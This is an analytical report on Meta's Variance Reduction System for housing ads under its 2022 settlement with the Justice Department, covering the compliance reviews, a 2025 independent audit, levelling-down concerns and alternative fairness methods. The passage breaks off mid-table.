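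Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the ACLU, told Albert that it was "an overly technical report that still doesn't answer all the important technical questions." He objected that Guidehouse had reviewed Meta's spreadsheets rather than its internal data. He also wanted to know how many ads had far more than 1,000 impressions and how many users had no recorded sex or estimated race. He said an auditor that lacks such data should at least document how much is missing. Guidehouse declined to comment, citing client confidentiality, and Meta referred Albert to its earlier public statements.

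Gillmor's point about large ads matters because coverage gives every ad the same weight, so an ad with a million impressions counts no more than one with 1,001. If Meta's biggest housing ads were also its most skewed, the coverage figures would not show it. The later reports still put all ads above 1,000 impressions in one category, but their worst-case calculations and tests of Meta's sampling partly measured what the coverage figures could miss.

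Guidehouse had a conflict of interest because Meta proposed it and paid it. The settlement gave the government a say in the choice and required both sides to disclose any other work the reviewer had done for them in the previous five years. Guidehouse also published findings that Meta might have preferred not to publicize, including the sampling fault and the missing ads. But it made 27 observations over five reports, many of them repeated, and never concluded that any of them affected the result.

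The government defended the arrangement by pointing to the court's power. In January 2023, the US Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that Meta would have to give Guidehouse any information needed to check the targets, and that the judge would decide any dispute over access. It was the first time a court had overseen Meta's ad targeting and delivery. Under the settlement, the government could also ask Guidehouse for the data it had received.

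This was a large improvement on Facebook's earlier promises. In 2017, the company said it had fixed its ad checks, and nobody outside the company knew otherwise until ProPublica bought more ads. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta had to meet set numerical targets, and an outside firm had to explain in detail if it could not verify that Meta had met them.

Privacy was also a reason not to hand over individual records, since a consulting firm would then have held a file of users' names, addresses and estimated races, creating the risk that Meta's design was meant to avoid. But Guidehouse could have worked inside Meta's systems, picked a few hundred real ads at random, drawn its own samples before the lists of eligible users disappeared, and taken away only the totals. It could also have bought some housing ads and compared Meta's figures for them with what an advertiser sees. Either check would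 have tested the link between real delivery and Meta's spreadsheet, which is the weakest part of the evidence.

Guidehouse's work is convincing on whether Meta's reported totals met the targets, especially in mid-2024, when the margins were wider. Believing that the totals themselves were accurate requires much more trust in Meta.

### No public results after August 2024

In December 2023, Meta said it would post the reviewer's reports on its website on an ongoing basis, but the page shows no later update. The US Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists only five reports, the last from October 2024, which Guidehouse updated that December. The case page last changed on January 21, 2025. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan last changed their own Justice Department page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With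 Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, on January 24, 2025.

No report on a later period is public. Meta still had to report every four months until June 2026, so five more full periods should have produced results by then. The public figures cover less than half of VRS's time under court supervision.

Without the missing reports, outsiders can't check whether the mid-2024 improvement lasted or whether Meta ever missed a target in the final 22 months. The missing reports don't mean that Meta did miss one, or that Guidehouse stopped its reviews. The settlement's clause on compliance reports required Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the government, and did not mention the public.

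## 2025: independent tests of the system and of the targets

Guidehouse checked Meta's figures but did not buy any ads. In June 2025, Imana and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Southern California presented the first independent test of VRS on real ads, using only the tools that Meta offers any advertiser. Their paper also examines the settlement's targets and describes three ways Meta could meet them without helping many people find a home. These loopholes don't show that Meta used them, so evidence of what it did has to come from the ads.

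### A hundred men and one woman

The targets are based on impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example, in which Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the benchmark is an even split, the ad's variance is zero, because men and women each account for 100 impressions. Counting people instead would make the audience 99% men and the variance 49%.

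This oversight was in both the formula and the settlement agreement that the U.S. Department of Justice negotiated. The agreement required the two sides to discuss other ways of measuring the gap while Meta was building VRS, but it described all of them as measures of impressions.

The benchmark has a related problem, because it gives more weight to people who saw more ads of any kind in the previous 30 days. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that a nondiscrimination goal should not depend on past ad delivery. If Meta's software already shows more ads to one group, the benchmark for that group's share of housing ads is higher too. But Meta has few chances to show ads to someone who opens Facebook once a week, and a benchmark that didn't account for this would be hard to meet.

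There is no evidence that Meta met its targets by showing ads to the same few people, though this could have happened to some extent without anyone intending it. When Meta trained VRS, showing an ad to the same woman twice earned as much reward as showing it to two different women. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach, which would remove the problem.

### Leaving out the largest ads

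Coverage counts every ad equally, so the 19% of larger housing ads that are allowed to exceed a racial variance of 10% might be the largest ones. Imana and colleagues calculated how much ad delivery that would exempt, using a sample of almost 33,000 American political ads from 2024 with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. They chose political ads because Meta publishes spending and audience data for them.

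| Share of ads exempted | Impressions exempted if Meta picks the largest ads | Impressions exempted if Meta picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% threshold) | 1.03 billion (78.9%) | 250 million (19%) |
| 39% (race, 5% threshold) | 1.19 billion (90.3%) | 517 million (39%) |

The two columns differ so much because a few ads receive most of the impressions. Housing ads probably follow a similar pattern, but it may be less extreme than the pattern for political ads in a presidential election year. The sample included ads with as few as 300 impressions, while these two targets apply only to ads with more than 1,000. Leaving out the smaller ads would lower the percentages in the middle column somewhat.

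Imana and colleagues say Meta had full leeway to choose which ads met the threshold. That is true of the targets, but the settlement also required Meta to build a system to reduce variance in housing ads, with no exception for big advertisers. The government could have argued that Meta broke that requirement by switching VRS off for them.

The researchers recommend that the reviewer compare the size and spending of ads that meet the threshold with those of ads that don't. Guidehouse already had each ad's impression totals, so it could have made the size comparison with the table Meta gave it. The researchers also suggest setting separate coverage targets for small and large advertisers.

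There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest ads. Coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with more than 300, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about an ad with a million. The researchers' experiment can't resolve this either, because their ads averaged about 1,500 impressions.

### Closing a gap by showing fewer ads

Meta could also close a gap by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it more, without showing it more often to the other group. This is *levelling down*, the term Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* for making a better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Moving an impression from a man to a woman is not levelling down, because the woman gains the impression.

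The settlement limited the gap between groups but set no minimum number of impressions. In *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) had simulated what a profit-seeking platform would do under a rule like this. In one scenario, men and women were equally likely to click on an ad for an opportunity such as a job or a home. Each click earned the platform 20 units of revenue, while showing a man the best alternative ad earned it 3 units. The platform therefore showed the opportunity ad only to men with more than a 15% chance of clicking, about 9% of all men.

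The researchers then raised the value of showing the alternative ad to women. Once that value passed 20 units, no woman saw the opportunity ad, because even a guaranteed click on it would have earned less. At about 35 units, requiring that equal shares of men and women see the opportunity ad made matters worse, because the most profitable way to comply was to show it to nobody. With smaller price differences, the rule gained women some showings, but fewer than men lost.

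A twelvefold price difference is far larger than the one Lambrecht and Tucker found in Facebook's suggested bids. VRS also adjusts bids by a fixed multiplier and doesn't search for the most profitable way to comply. The simulation shows why a platform might want to level down, but only tests on real ads could show whether VRS did.

### Buying the same ad twice

Imana and colleagues needed to run the same ad with and without VRS. They inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that labeling an ad as housing switches VRS on. They couldn't use housing ads, because Meta refuses to run those without the label. But Meta did not seem to reject other ads that carried the label, so the researchers bought ads for other things and labeled one copy of each as housing.

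The researchers chose six ads that they thought Meta might deliver unevenly. One was for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, and another was for golf, which they expected to go mostly to white men. Two promoted Arizona State University and Colorado State University, which had appeared in the team's earlier audit of education ads. The last two were for insurance and a financial product.

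Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with 7,500 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. As in the earlier audits, the study used viewers' locations as a proxy for their race. Every ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and had clicks as its objective. Each received at least 1,100 impressions, well above the 300 at which the settlement's targets begin to apply.

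The team targeted the two copies of each ad at different randomly chosen audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. It tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs of ads, the racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. With VRS, it was below 5% in 15 pairs. The gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without VRS, and VRS reduced it further in some cases.

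Because the copies targeted separate audiences, they may have faced different rival bids. Ordinary paired ads avoid this problem by targeting the same people. Chance differences in competition are very unlikely to have produced the same racial result all 18 times, but they matter more for the smaller effects on cost.

### A benchmark taken from the results

To calculate variance, the researchers needed the makeup of each ad's eligible audience, which Meta does not tell advertisers. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads that ran with VRS. This gave a benchmark of 42% Black and 58% white users, and 45% men and 55% women.

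This method favors VRS. If VRS had steered every ad to an audience that was 60% Black, the estimated benchmark would also have been 60%, and VRS would have appeared to work perfectly. By itself, a low variance against this benchmark shows only that the VRS ads reached similar audiences.

The researchers could partly check the estimated benchmark. Meta matches the names on an uploaded list to user accounts and gives a range for the number it finds. When the researchers uploaded each group separately and took the middle of each range, the matched accounts were 43% Black, 57% white, 45% male and 55% female, all within one percentage point of the benchmark. These figures don't depend on who later saw the ads. Balanced lists led to unbalanced audiences because Meta found accounts for more of the white voters and more of the women.

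But the match rates count accounts, while the settlement's benchmark counts the ads those accounts saw. If the Black users had each seen 20% more ads in the previous month than the white users, the true benchmark would have been about 48% Black, not 43%. VRS delivered 42%, so it would have had to miss the true benchmark by an amount that happened to cancel out the difference in activity. That is possible but less likely than the simpler explanation that both groups were about equally active and VRS worked.

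Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair product ad's impressions without VRS and 43% to 44% with it, so VRS reduced the ad's skew unless the correct benchmark was above about 52% Black. The finding that VRS reduced the skew is therefore fairly secure, but the exact variances, including the 15 results below 5%, are less so.

### How far the result applies to housing ads

Meta set the size of its bid adjustments using past auctions for housing ads. A golf ad competes with different ads and has different predicted clicks, so the same adjustment may have a larger or smaller effect on it. The researchers also picked ads whose delivery they expected to be skewed, and real housing ads may start with smaller gaps.

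The audiences may have made the task easier for VRS. The Black and white voters came from different media markets, so any clue to where a user lived was also a clue to the user's race. VRS relies on such indirect clues, which would be weaker for an apartment ad aimed at a single city. To save money, the team did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed. They had found in their education audit that reversing them made little difference. Both copies of each ad used the same arrangement, so a regional preference for golf would have affected them equally.

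The experiment measured only Black and white users, while the settlement also covers Hispanic users and a combined group for everyone else. The test also lasted only one day, so it can't show how VRS performs over a campaign of several weeks. Because VRS took a few hours to have an effect, the results may understate what it can do.

Even so, the audit supplied evidence that the official reviews lacked, because it examined real ad delivery. Given how consistent the racial results were, VRS was very likely operating in practice.

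### Fewer people for the same money

On average, VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%.

The lower reach and the higher cost are largely the same result, because every ad had the same budget. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without VRS and 902 with it, the cost per thousand rises from $20 to about $22.20. The paper gives no margin of error for either average. Most but not all pairs moved in the same direction.

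Meta wrote in its technical paper that bid multipliers do not necessarily change what an advertiser pays. But in these tests, advertisers paid more on average per person reached, which suggests that they cover at least part of the cost of the auctions an ad wins only because of VRS.

However, the housing label may do more than switch on VRS. In 2023 Meta said it was removing some of the inputs its ranking models used for housing, employment and credit ads. If that made the models worse at predicting clicks, labeled ads could have cost more even if their bids hadn't changed. The researchers could have checked this by comparing costs for ads with the employment and credit labels, but they published only demographic results for those ads.

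An extra cost of about 12% is modest for a landlord with one apartment to fill, who might spend $22 instead of $20. It matters more to a housing nonprofit with a fixed budget, which would reach about a tenth fewer people. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget between demographic groups, they reached more people than with VRS for the same money, so balancing the audience did not have to cost this much.

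### Did both groups lose?

Total reach can fall even when one group gains, so a fall alone does not prove levelling down. To check for levelling down, Imana and colleagues looked at the six pairs that used the hair product ad, three for race and three for gender.

In four of the six comparisons, all three by gender and one by race, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In another racial comparison, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number.

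The racial case must have been unusual. Suppose the ad reached 1,000 people without VRS, with the same racial split as its impressions. About 620 would be Black and 380 white. If VRS cut total reach by the average of about 10%, the ad would reach about 390 Black users and 510 white users, 130 more white users than before. The number of white users would fall only if total reach dropped by roughly 30% or more, or if Meta showed the ad repeatedly to the same white users. The second possibility is the weakness in the targets illustrated by the example of the 100 men and one woman. The paper does not report which happened.

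The researchers later corrected the gender results because the version published at the conference had miscalculated how VRS affected reach and cost for men in the hair product tests. The counts given here come from the corrected version. The error involved three of the four cases of levelling down, but the researchers say the correction does not affect their conclusions. The racial results and the averages for all 36 pairs are unchanged.

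The audit therefore shows that VRS can reduce the number of viewers in both groups, and did so several times with one ad. Six comparisons can't show how common this was among housing ads. They also don't show that Meta intended this, since higher prices per person would have the same effect.

### Job and credit ads

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads in 2023, using what it described as the same system. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair product ad to three more audiences with each label, employment and credit.

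| Label on the hair product ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users | Distance from the 42% benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% to 65% | 18 to 23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55% to 60% | 13 to 18 points |
| Housing | 43% to 44% | 1 to 2 points |

With only two racial groups, the distance in the last column is the same as the variance. All the ads labeled as employment or credit stayed above 10%, the limit for most housing ads. Judging by the midpoint of each range, the housing label removed more than nine tenths of the gap, and the other two labels removed about a quarter.

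This comparison also strengthens the main experiment. All three labels limit targeting in similar ways, so those limits can't explain why only the housing label changed the audience so much.

The researchers call the voluntary extension commendable but conclude that it did not work as people would expect from Meta's description, which they see as further evidence that self-regulation is rarely enough. Meta never published targets for job and credit ads, so it did not break any by allowing a larger gap. It may have been more cautious with these ads because it had questioned whether equal delivery is right for jobs when groups differ in interest. But it had not told the public that the correction would be weaker.

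The evidence is more limited than for housing because it comes from one ad for a hair product, shown to a few audiences. Real job ads might produce different results. Still, the difference between the labels was large and appeared in every audience, and the most obvious explanation is a legal duty to meet a published target.

### No public reply and no repeat

Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. A repeat would be cheap because the 72 ads in the 36 pairs had a combined budget of $1,440, and the researchers published their data.

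Later work has mostly relied on the audit. Ebadolahi concludes in an explainer that VRS falls short of the minimum standards for a nondiscriminatory system, but two of the audit's researchers advised on the explainer, so it isn't independent support. Corpus and Koenecke cite the audit for their claim that VRS significantly increases costs. Their own experiment was on Google, where VRS does not operate. They also point out that advertisers can't change the benchmark VRS uses, which is the makeup of the eligible audience. A public agency, for example, might want its audience to match the local population or to include more Spanish speakers.

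Imana and colleagues also foresaw that if test ads contradicted Meta's figures, Meta could attribute the difference to the random noise it adds for privacy. They questioned why Meta needs so much protection for race estimates that anyone could make from a surname and a ZIP code. But noise would be a weak explanation for a disagreement across dozens of ads, because most of the errors should cancel out.

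### Does levelling down defeat the purpose?

People wanted Meta to change its system so that those who had been missing housing ads would see them, and levelling down doesn't achieve this. If an ad reaches 600 people in group A and 200 in group B, cutting group A to 200 makes the audiences equal, but nobody in group B learns about a home they would otherwise have missed.

Philosophers have long used this kind of case to argue against the idea that equality is valuable in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply it to machine learning, where many methods define fairness only as a small gap between groups. They argue that levelling down harms the better-served group for no good reason, shows too little concern for everyone affected, and wastes a chance to improve disadvantaged people's lives. It also conflicts with theories of justice that give priority to the worst off or aim to ensure everyone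 has enough. They propose setting a minimum level of performance for each group, so that a system has to improve its performance for the worse-served group.

One of their examples is cancer screening. Making a test worse for one group does not help anyone in another, because diagnosing one patient correctly does not make it harder to diagnose the next. Apartments are different because only one household can rent each one. Suppose an ad reaches 600 people in group A and 200 in group B, and everyone who sees it is equally likely to apply and be accepted. The chance that the apartment goes to someone in B is 25%. Reducing the number of people reached in A to 200 raises that chance to 50%, even though no more people in B see the ad.

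The same reasoning applies when both groups lose viewers. If the ad reached 220 people in A and 180 in B, group B's chance would still be 45%. This matters for segregation, the concern behind the Justice Department's own ad tests. If fewer white users see ads for homes in a mostly white town, the Black users who see them face less competition.

This answers the usual objection, but only for part of what the settlement regulated. The settlement also applied to ads for mortgages and homeowner's insurance. A bank that lends to one customer can generally lend to another, so levelling down those ads helps nobody. Even with apartments, the gain depends on homes being scarce. In a city with many vacancies, less competition for each home does little for people in group B, who mainly need to hear about more homes.

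A narrower legal defense is that equal delivery removes the legal wrong even if nobody gains. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination but does not require anyone to advertise, so a landlord who cancels an ad has not treated one group worse than another. This argument might satisfy a court, but it is a weak reason to welcome the result, because supporters presented the settlement as a way to widen access to housing.

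The dispute is partly about who should pay. When Baumann and colleagues required their simulated platform to keep the total number of impressions constant, women received more impressions, men received fewer, and the platform earned less. They warn that a real platform could pass this cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevented it. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar rule for VRS, or a change in how Meta sets prices so that it shares the cost. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, a theoretical study, finds that raising an opportunity advertiser's bid or budget to balance exposure can increase competition, and with it the platform's revenue, which suggests that the cost to the platform may not be inevitable.

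## Other ways to correct delivery

In the 2025 tests, VRS raised the cost of reaching people by about 12%. The settlement did not prescribe a method, so Meta could have corrected delivery at other points, such as the advertiser's budget or the predictions.

| Method | Where it acts | Who needs demographic data | Who pays first | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid adjustment (VRS) | Bids, after each batch of impressions | Meta, to measure each audience | Mostly the advertiser | The results, by buying test ads |
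| Limits built into the auction | The choice of winner | Meta, for each user | Meta, in lost revenue | The adjustments, if Meta disclosed them |
| Taxes and subsidies | The price of each group | Meta, for each user | The advertiser, or Meta if it subsidizes more than it taxes | The rates, if Meta disclosed them |
| Splitting the budget | The campaign | The advertiser or Meta, for each user | The advertiser | Money spent and people reached in each group |
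| No relevance ranking | The predictions | Nobody | The advertiser, in fewer clicks | Whether two different ads reach the same audience |

### One target, three ways to meet it

In the earlier example, the landlord's ad was worth $20 per thousand impressions in group A and $15 in group B, and the rival shoe ad was worth $17 in both. Suppose the landlord's ad gets 5,000 impressions in A and, because real auctions vary, 1,000 in B, and Meta has to make those two numbers equal. If every ad pays what its impressions are worth, giving the landlord's ad a thousand of the shoe ad's impressions in B costs Meta $2 in revenue, and giving the shoe ad a thousand of the landlord's impressions in A costs $3.

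| Way to reach parity | Impressions in A and B | Meta's loss | Meta's loss if the shoe ad is worth $25 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4,000 in B | 5,000 and 5,000 | $8 | $40 |
| Move 2,000 from A to B | 3,000 and 3,000 | $10 | $26 |
| Remove 4,000 from A | 1,000 and 1,000 | $12 | $12 |

At the original prices, adding impressions is cheapest for Meta, provided the landlord can spend another $60. When group B becomes expensive to reach, removing impressions is cheapest. This is why the platform in the simulations by Baumann and colleagues stopped showing an ad to anyone once the price difference grew large enough.

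A rule against reducing total impressions would prevent Meta from choosing the $12 option and leave it with a loss of $26. The effect on the public would then depend on who bears that loss. If Meta added the $26 to the landlord's bill of $105, a landlord with only $105 to spend would get about 4,800 impressions instead of 6,000.

*Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) extends Baumann and colleagues' model by counting the harm to people who miss information they need to make sense of their situation. When that harm was large, parity rules reduced it at a modest cost. But when the simulated platform weighted this harm heavily without a parity rule, it could overcorrect by showing the ads mostly to the disadvantaged group. The extended model also counts harm from misleading or repetitive ads, which equal delivery doesn't prevent.

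### Limits built into the auction

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, would change how the auction picks a winner. The platform sets limits on the makeup of each advertiser's audience:

**Lower limit ≤ advertiser's wins in one group ÷ advertiser's wins in all groups ≤ upper limit**

They then look for the auction that earns the platform the most within those limits. Under standard assumptions about bids, they prove that this auction adds a fixed amount, which can be negative, to each advertiser's adjusted bid for each group, and that the highest total wins.

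In their example of the problem, men and women visit a website in turn. A job advertiser bids $1 for each visitor, a clothing advertiser bids $1 for each woman, and each has a $30 budget. Ties go to either ad at random, so the job ad wins every man but only half the women. Its money runs out after 20 men and 10 women have seen it. Adding one cent to its bid for women would break every tie in its favor, and the same $30 would reach about 15 men and 15 women. The correction is almost free here because the two bids for women are equal.

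To estimate the cost in a real market, the researchers used bids that advertisers had placed on Yahoo search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data did not describe users, so the researchers used pairs of keywords in place of pairs of demographic groups. They chose 3,282 pairs with unbalanced results and required each advertiser to win both keywords equally often. The platform lost less than 5% of its revenue, and advertisers' overall shares of the auctions barely changed.

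That is encouraging, but the study used keywords as a rough substitute for people and didn't show ads to anyone. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores campaigns starting and stopping, and that it needs a separate limit for every combination of traits. The limits apply to shares rather than totals, so Meta could meet them by showing an ad to fewer people in one group rather than more in another. Meta would also have to give the auction each user's estimated race, which VRS avoids. But a reviewer could read the added amounts directly, without having to interpret a neural network.

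*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) proposes a rule that needs no demographic data. If every advertiser bids similar amounts for two users, those users must have similar chances of seeing each ad. An ordinary auction breaks this rule when a slight difference in bids causes the two users to see different ads.

The rule addresses the way an auction magnifies small differences. Suppose the landlord and the shoe seller shared each group's slots in proportion to what their ads were worth. The landlord would win 54% of the slots in group A and 47% in group B, instead of all the slots in A and none in B. The remaining gap would reflect the difference in predicted clicks, which the rule does not change. Some slots would go to the less valuable ad, at a cost to Meta or the advertisers.

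### Taxes and subsidies on bids

A platform could keep the auction unchanged and adjust the prices. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) models advertisers with fixed budgets competing for a limited number of slots. The platform taxes a housing advertiser's impressions in the group that sees its ad too often and subsidizes its impressions in the other group by the same amount.

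At $17 per thousand impressions, a click costs the landlord 85 cents in A and $1.13 in B. A tax of $2.43 per thousand impressions in A and an equal subsidy in B would make a click cost about 97 cents in both. If the landlord then bought equal numbers of impressions in each, the tax would exactly fund the subsidy. The landlord would bear the cost, paying about 97 cents a click instead of 85.

The platform can find the right tax without knowing what each user is worth to each advertiser. It sets a tax, observes who gets the slots, and adjusts:

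**New tax = old tax + step size × remaining gap**

VRS also measures and adjusts, but its multiplier stays the same size whether the gap is 2 percentage points or 20.

Peysakhovich and colleagues also show how parity can backfire. In one example, an advertiser values a slot in group B at 1.5 and a slot in group A at 0.4. Without a parity rule, it buys a third of a slot in B. With the rule, it has to buy equal amounts in both groups, but a slot in each group costs 2 in total and is worth only 1.9 to it, so it buys nothing. A second advertiser under the same rule also buys nothing, and nobody sees either ad. The other advertisers gain because they face less competition and pay lower prices.

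Total exposure never fell this way in the researchers' randomly generated markets, but almost all the advertisers there spent their full budgets. The researchers don't know how common the problem would be in real markets. All three worked at Meta and published their paper in October 2022, so people there had described this risk before Meta turned on VRS.

A suggested alternative is a floor, which requires housing ads as a whole to win at least a set number of ad slots in a group. The platform meets the floor with a single subsidy for that group, and can't comply by withholding ads from another group. In the simulations, the floor mostly shifted benefits from other advertisers to the subsidized ones. But a floor doesn't guarantee equal delivery, and someone has to choose its level. A floor for only one racial group would also be harder to defend in court than the settlement's benchmark, which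 protects any group that an ad underserves.

### Splitting the budget by group

An advertiser who wants a balanced audience could buy ads for each group separately. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, tried this in Durham and Greensboro, two North Carolina cities that let residents vote on public projects. The goal was for the voters to resemble each city's population.

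Facebook's own targeting categories were a poor way to reach Black voters. Black residents made up 37% of Durham's population, but only 21% of the surveyed voters recruited through an ad aimed at people with an interest in African American culture. An ad aimed at everybody recruited more Black voters per dollar. When the researchers instead uploaded a list of Black registered voters, the share rose to 69%, though such lists leave out people who never registered.

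Equal spending produced unequal results. In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the campaign for Black voters and the one for other voters. The average cost per click rose when the researchers divided a list of Black voters into four random parts and ran a smaller campaign for each, at $25 a day instead of $100 a day for the whole list.

This makes it expensive to run a campaign for every combination of race, age and gender. Gelauff and colleagues wrote an algorithm that merges the groups into a few campaigns and sets their budgets. In a simulation with 12 groups, four campaigns gave 11 of the groups at least their full share of the votes, at about $34 per vote. When the target was lowered to 70% of a full share, all 12 groups reached it and the cost fell to about $25 per vote.

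Imana and colleagues tested a simpler version against VRS in 2025. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS, in 36 comparisons using the same six ads as their main test. Among Black, white, female and male users alike, the split campaigns reached more people in the large majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person.

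This is the best evidence that Meta could have balanced audiences more cheaply. It doesn't show that balancing adds no cost, because the researchers did not compare the split campaigns with a single uncorrected ad. The Greensboro test suggests that splitting itself adds cost. The researchers reported reach and cost for the split campaigns but not variance, so it is unclear whether splitting would meet the settlement's targets. If it didn't, it could not fully replace VRS, even if it reached more people.

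The paper doesn't establish why splitting did better. One possibility is that ordinary bidding software can look for the people who are cheapest to reach within each group, while VRS raises bids by a fixed proportion for everyone its score favors.

Equal budgets can also leave a gap in impressions. If a thousand impressions cost $17 in group A and $25 in group B, spending $10 on each buys 588 in A and 400 in B. The variance from an even benchmark is 9.5%, which passes the settlement's 10% threshold but fails the 5% one. Spending $8.10 on A and $11.90 on B would buy about 476 in each, but the buyer has to know the prices and keep adjusting as they change.

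Landlords could not use this method on their own. Housing advertisers have been unable to target by gender since 2019, and a tool that let them target white and Black audiences separately would also let them advertise to only one of the two. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split the budget for the advertiser, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. Meta already offers tools that divide budgets automatically.

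Splitting a campaign by two genders and the settlement's four racial groups would create eight campaigns, each with $2.50 of a $20 budget. Adding familial status would double the number. People whose race Meta can't estimate would need a campaign of their own, much as Greensboro ran one for residents missing from the voter lists. Meta would also have to sort each user by estimated race before showing them an ad, which would strengthen the legal objection to race-based treatment.

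But splitting would be much easier to check than VRS. Meta could report how much it spent on each group and how many people it reached, neither of which was in Guidehouse's table.

### Turning off relevance ranking

All of these methods leave Meta's predictions in place and work around them. Imana and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting users turn off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit ads, while keeping it for other products and entertainment.

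If Meta turned off relevance ranking in the landlord example, it might use the average predicted click rate, 1.75%, for everyone. The landlord's ad would then be worth $17.50 per thousand impressions in both groups and would beat the $17 shoe ad. Turning off relevance ranking removes skew caused by predictions, including those based on the people pictured in an ad, but not skew caused by rivals' higher bids for one group.

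The landlord would also lose some clicks, because the ad would go to more people who don't want it. With equal delivery, the landlord would again lose about one click in eight, whichever method was used.

This approach largely avoids the legal objection to demographic targets, because Meta would not need to estimate anyone's race to deliver the ads. An outsider could check it with a paired-ad audit, in which two housing ads with different pictures but the same targeting and budget should reach similar audiences. Advertisers can't run this test by choosing reach instead of clicks as their goal, because the 2019 and 2021 audits found skew with that setting too.

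If users have to turn the setting on themselves, few probably will, because few people change defaults and those who never see certain housing ads have little reason to look for it. Turning it on by default would solve that problem but would show apartment ads to many people who aren't planning to move. Imana and colleagues did not test the idea, and only Meta could.

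## 2026: the end of court supervision

The settlement between Meta and the Justice Department was due to expire on June 27, 2026, four years after Judge Koeltl approved it. Unless it was extended, it would end without the need for a hearing, a final report or a ruling, and there is no public sign that either side asked for an extension. Neither Meta, the department nor Guidehouse appears to have published a closing statement on how well the Variance Reduction System (VRS) worked.

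The settlement didn't require anyone to publish results, and the first court supervision of Meta's ad delivery ended without a public account of its last 22 months.

### What Meta no longer has to do

Nearly all of Meta's duties under its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice lasted only for the settlement's term, including running VRS, limiting ad targeting and maintaining the public library of housing ads. Meta also had to keep all the data it had given Guidehouse until the term ended. After that, the settlement no longer barred Meta from deleting the tables that would show how VRS performed after August 2024.

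The government had also promised not to bring a new Fair Housing Act lawsuit during the term over the kinds of conduct described in its 2022 complaint. Meta is permanently released only from claims that the government had by June 27, 2022, so the government could now, in principle, sue over more recent ad delivery.

The targets had become much harder to enforce before June, because the government could go to the judge only after Meta had missed them for two periods in a row and the two sides had negotiated for 60 days. Guidehouse's reports on January to April came out on June 29 in 2023 and June 28 in 2024. On that schedule, its report on early 2026 would have arrived within days of the settlement's expiry, too late for the government to act on it.

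The last misses that the government could have taken to court in time were therefore in 2025. The final eight weeks, from May 1 to June 27, 2026, fell in a reporting period that would have ended in August, so Meta may never have had to report on them.

The settlement ended on a fixed date, whatever the results. That gave Meta certainty, but it also meant that good performance in the last months depended largely on Meta's goodwill. The two sides could have designed a better ending by requiring a final public report, or by letting supervision lapse only after Meta had met every target for a set number of periods.

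### Can anyone tell whether VRS is still running?

As far as the available record shows, Meta has not said publicly whether it kept VRS after June 2026. It had some reasons to keep it, since the software already existed, Meta had voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads, and switching it off would give future plaintiffs an obvious point to raise in court. But VRS made ads more expensive in the 2025 audit, and Meta no longer had a legal duty to meet the targets.

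An outsider could check whether the housing label still makes a large difference by repeating part of that audit. The label cut Black users' share of the hair product ad's impressions by at least 16 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 points between two ads with about 1,100 impressions each, or somewhat more if the same people saw an ad repeatedly. A single pair of ads costing $40 could therefore be enough to detect a similar effect, and several pairs would guard against an unusual day in the auction.

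If both copies now reached an audience that was about 60% Black, the tester would know that VRS was no longer correcting that ad, but not whether Meta had switched VRS off or let it become ineffective. If VRS did correct the test ads, the tester would not know how many real housing ads still had large gaps.

Meta should be able to answer that larger question if VRS is on, since the system has to measure an ad's audience to correct it. Publishing coverage figures every four months would take little extra work. Outsiders would still have to trust Meta's totals, but they could at least compare them with their own test ads.

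### New ranking models under an old correction

Meta has also changed the software that VRS must correct. In December 2024, it announced Andromeda, a new system for the first stage of ad selection, which narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates. In 2025, it described GEM, a much larger model that it uses to improve its other ad-ranking models.

VRS is partly protected against such changes because it measures each ad while it runs and responds to a gap whatever the cause. But Meta fixed the size of its bid adjustments using past auctions, so they may be too small if a new model makes sharper distinctions between users.

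The landlord example shows how this could happen. Suppose a new model predicts that group A will click on 2.4% of impressions instead of 2.0%, and group B on 1.2% instead of 1.5%. The landlord still bids $1 per click, the rival ad is still worth $17 per thousand impressions, and VRS still multiplies bids by 0.8 for the overserved group and by 1.2 for the underserved one.

| | Old model, group A | Old model, group B | New model, group A | New model, group B |
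|---|---|---|---|---|
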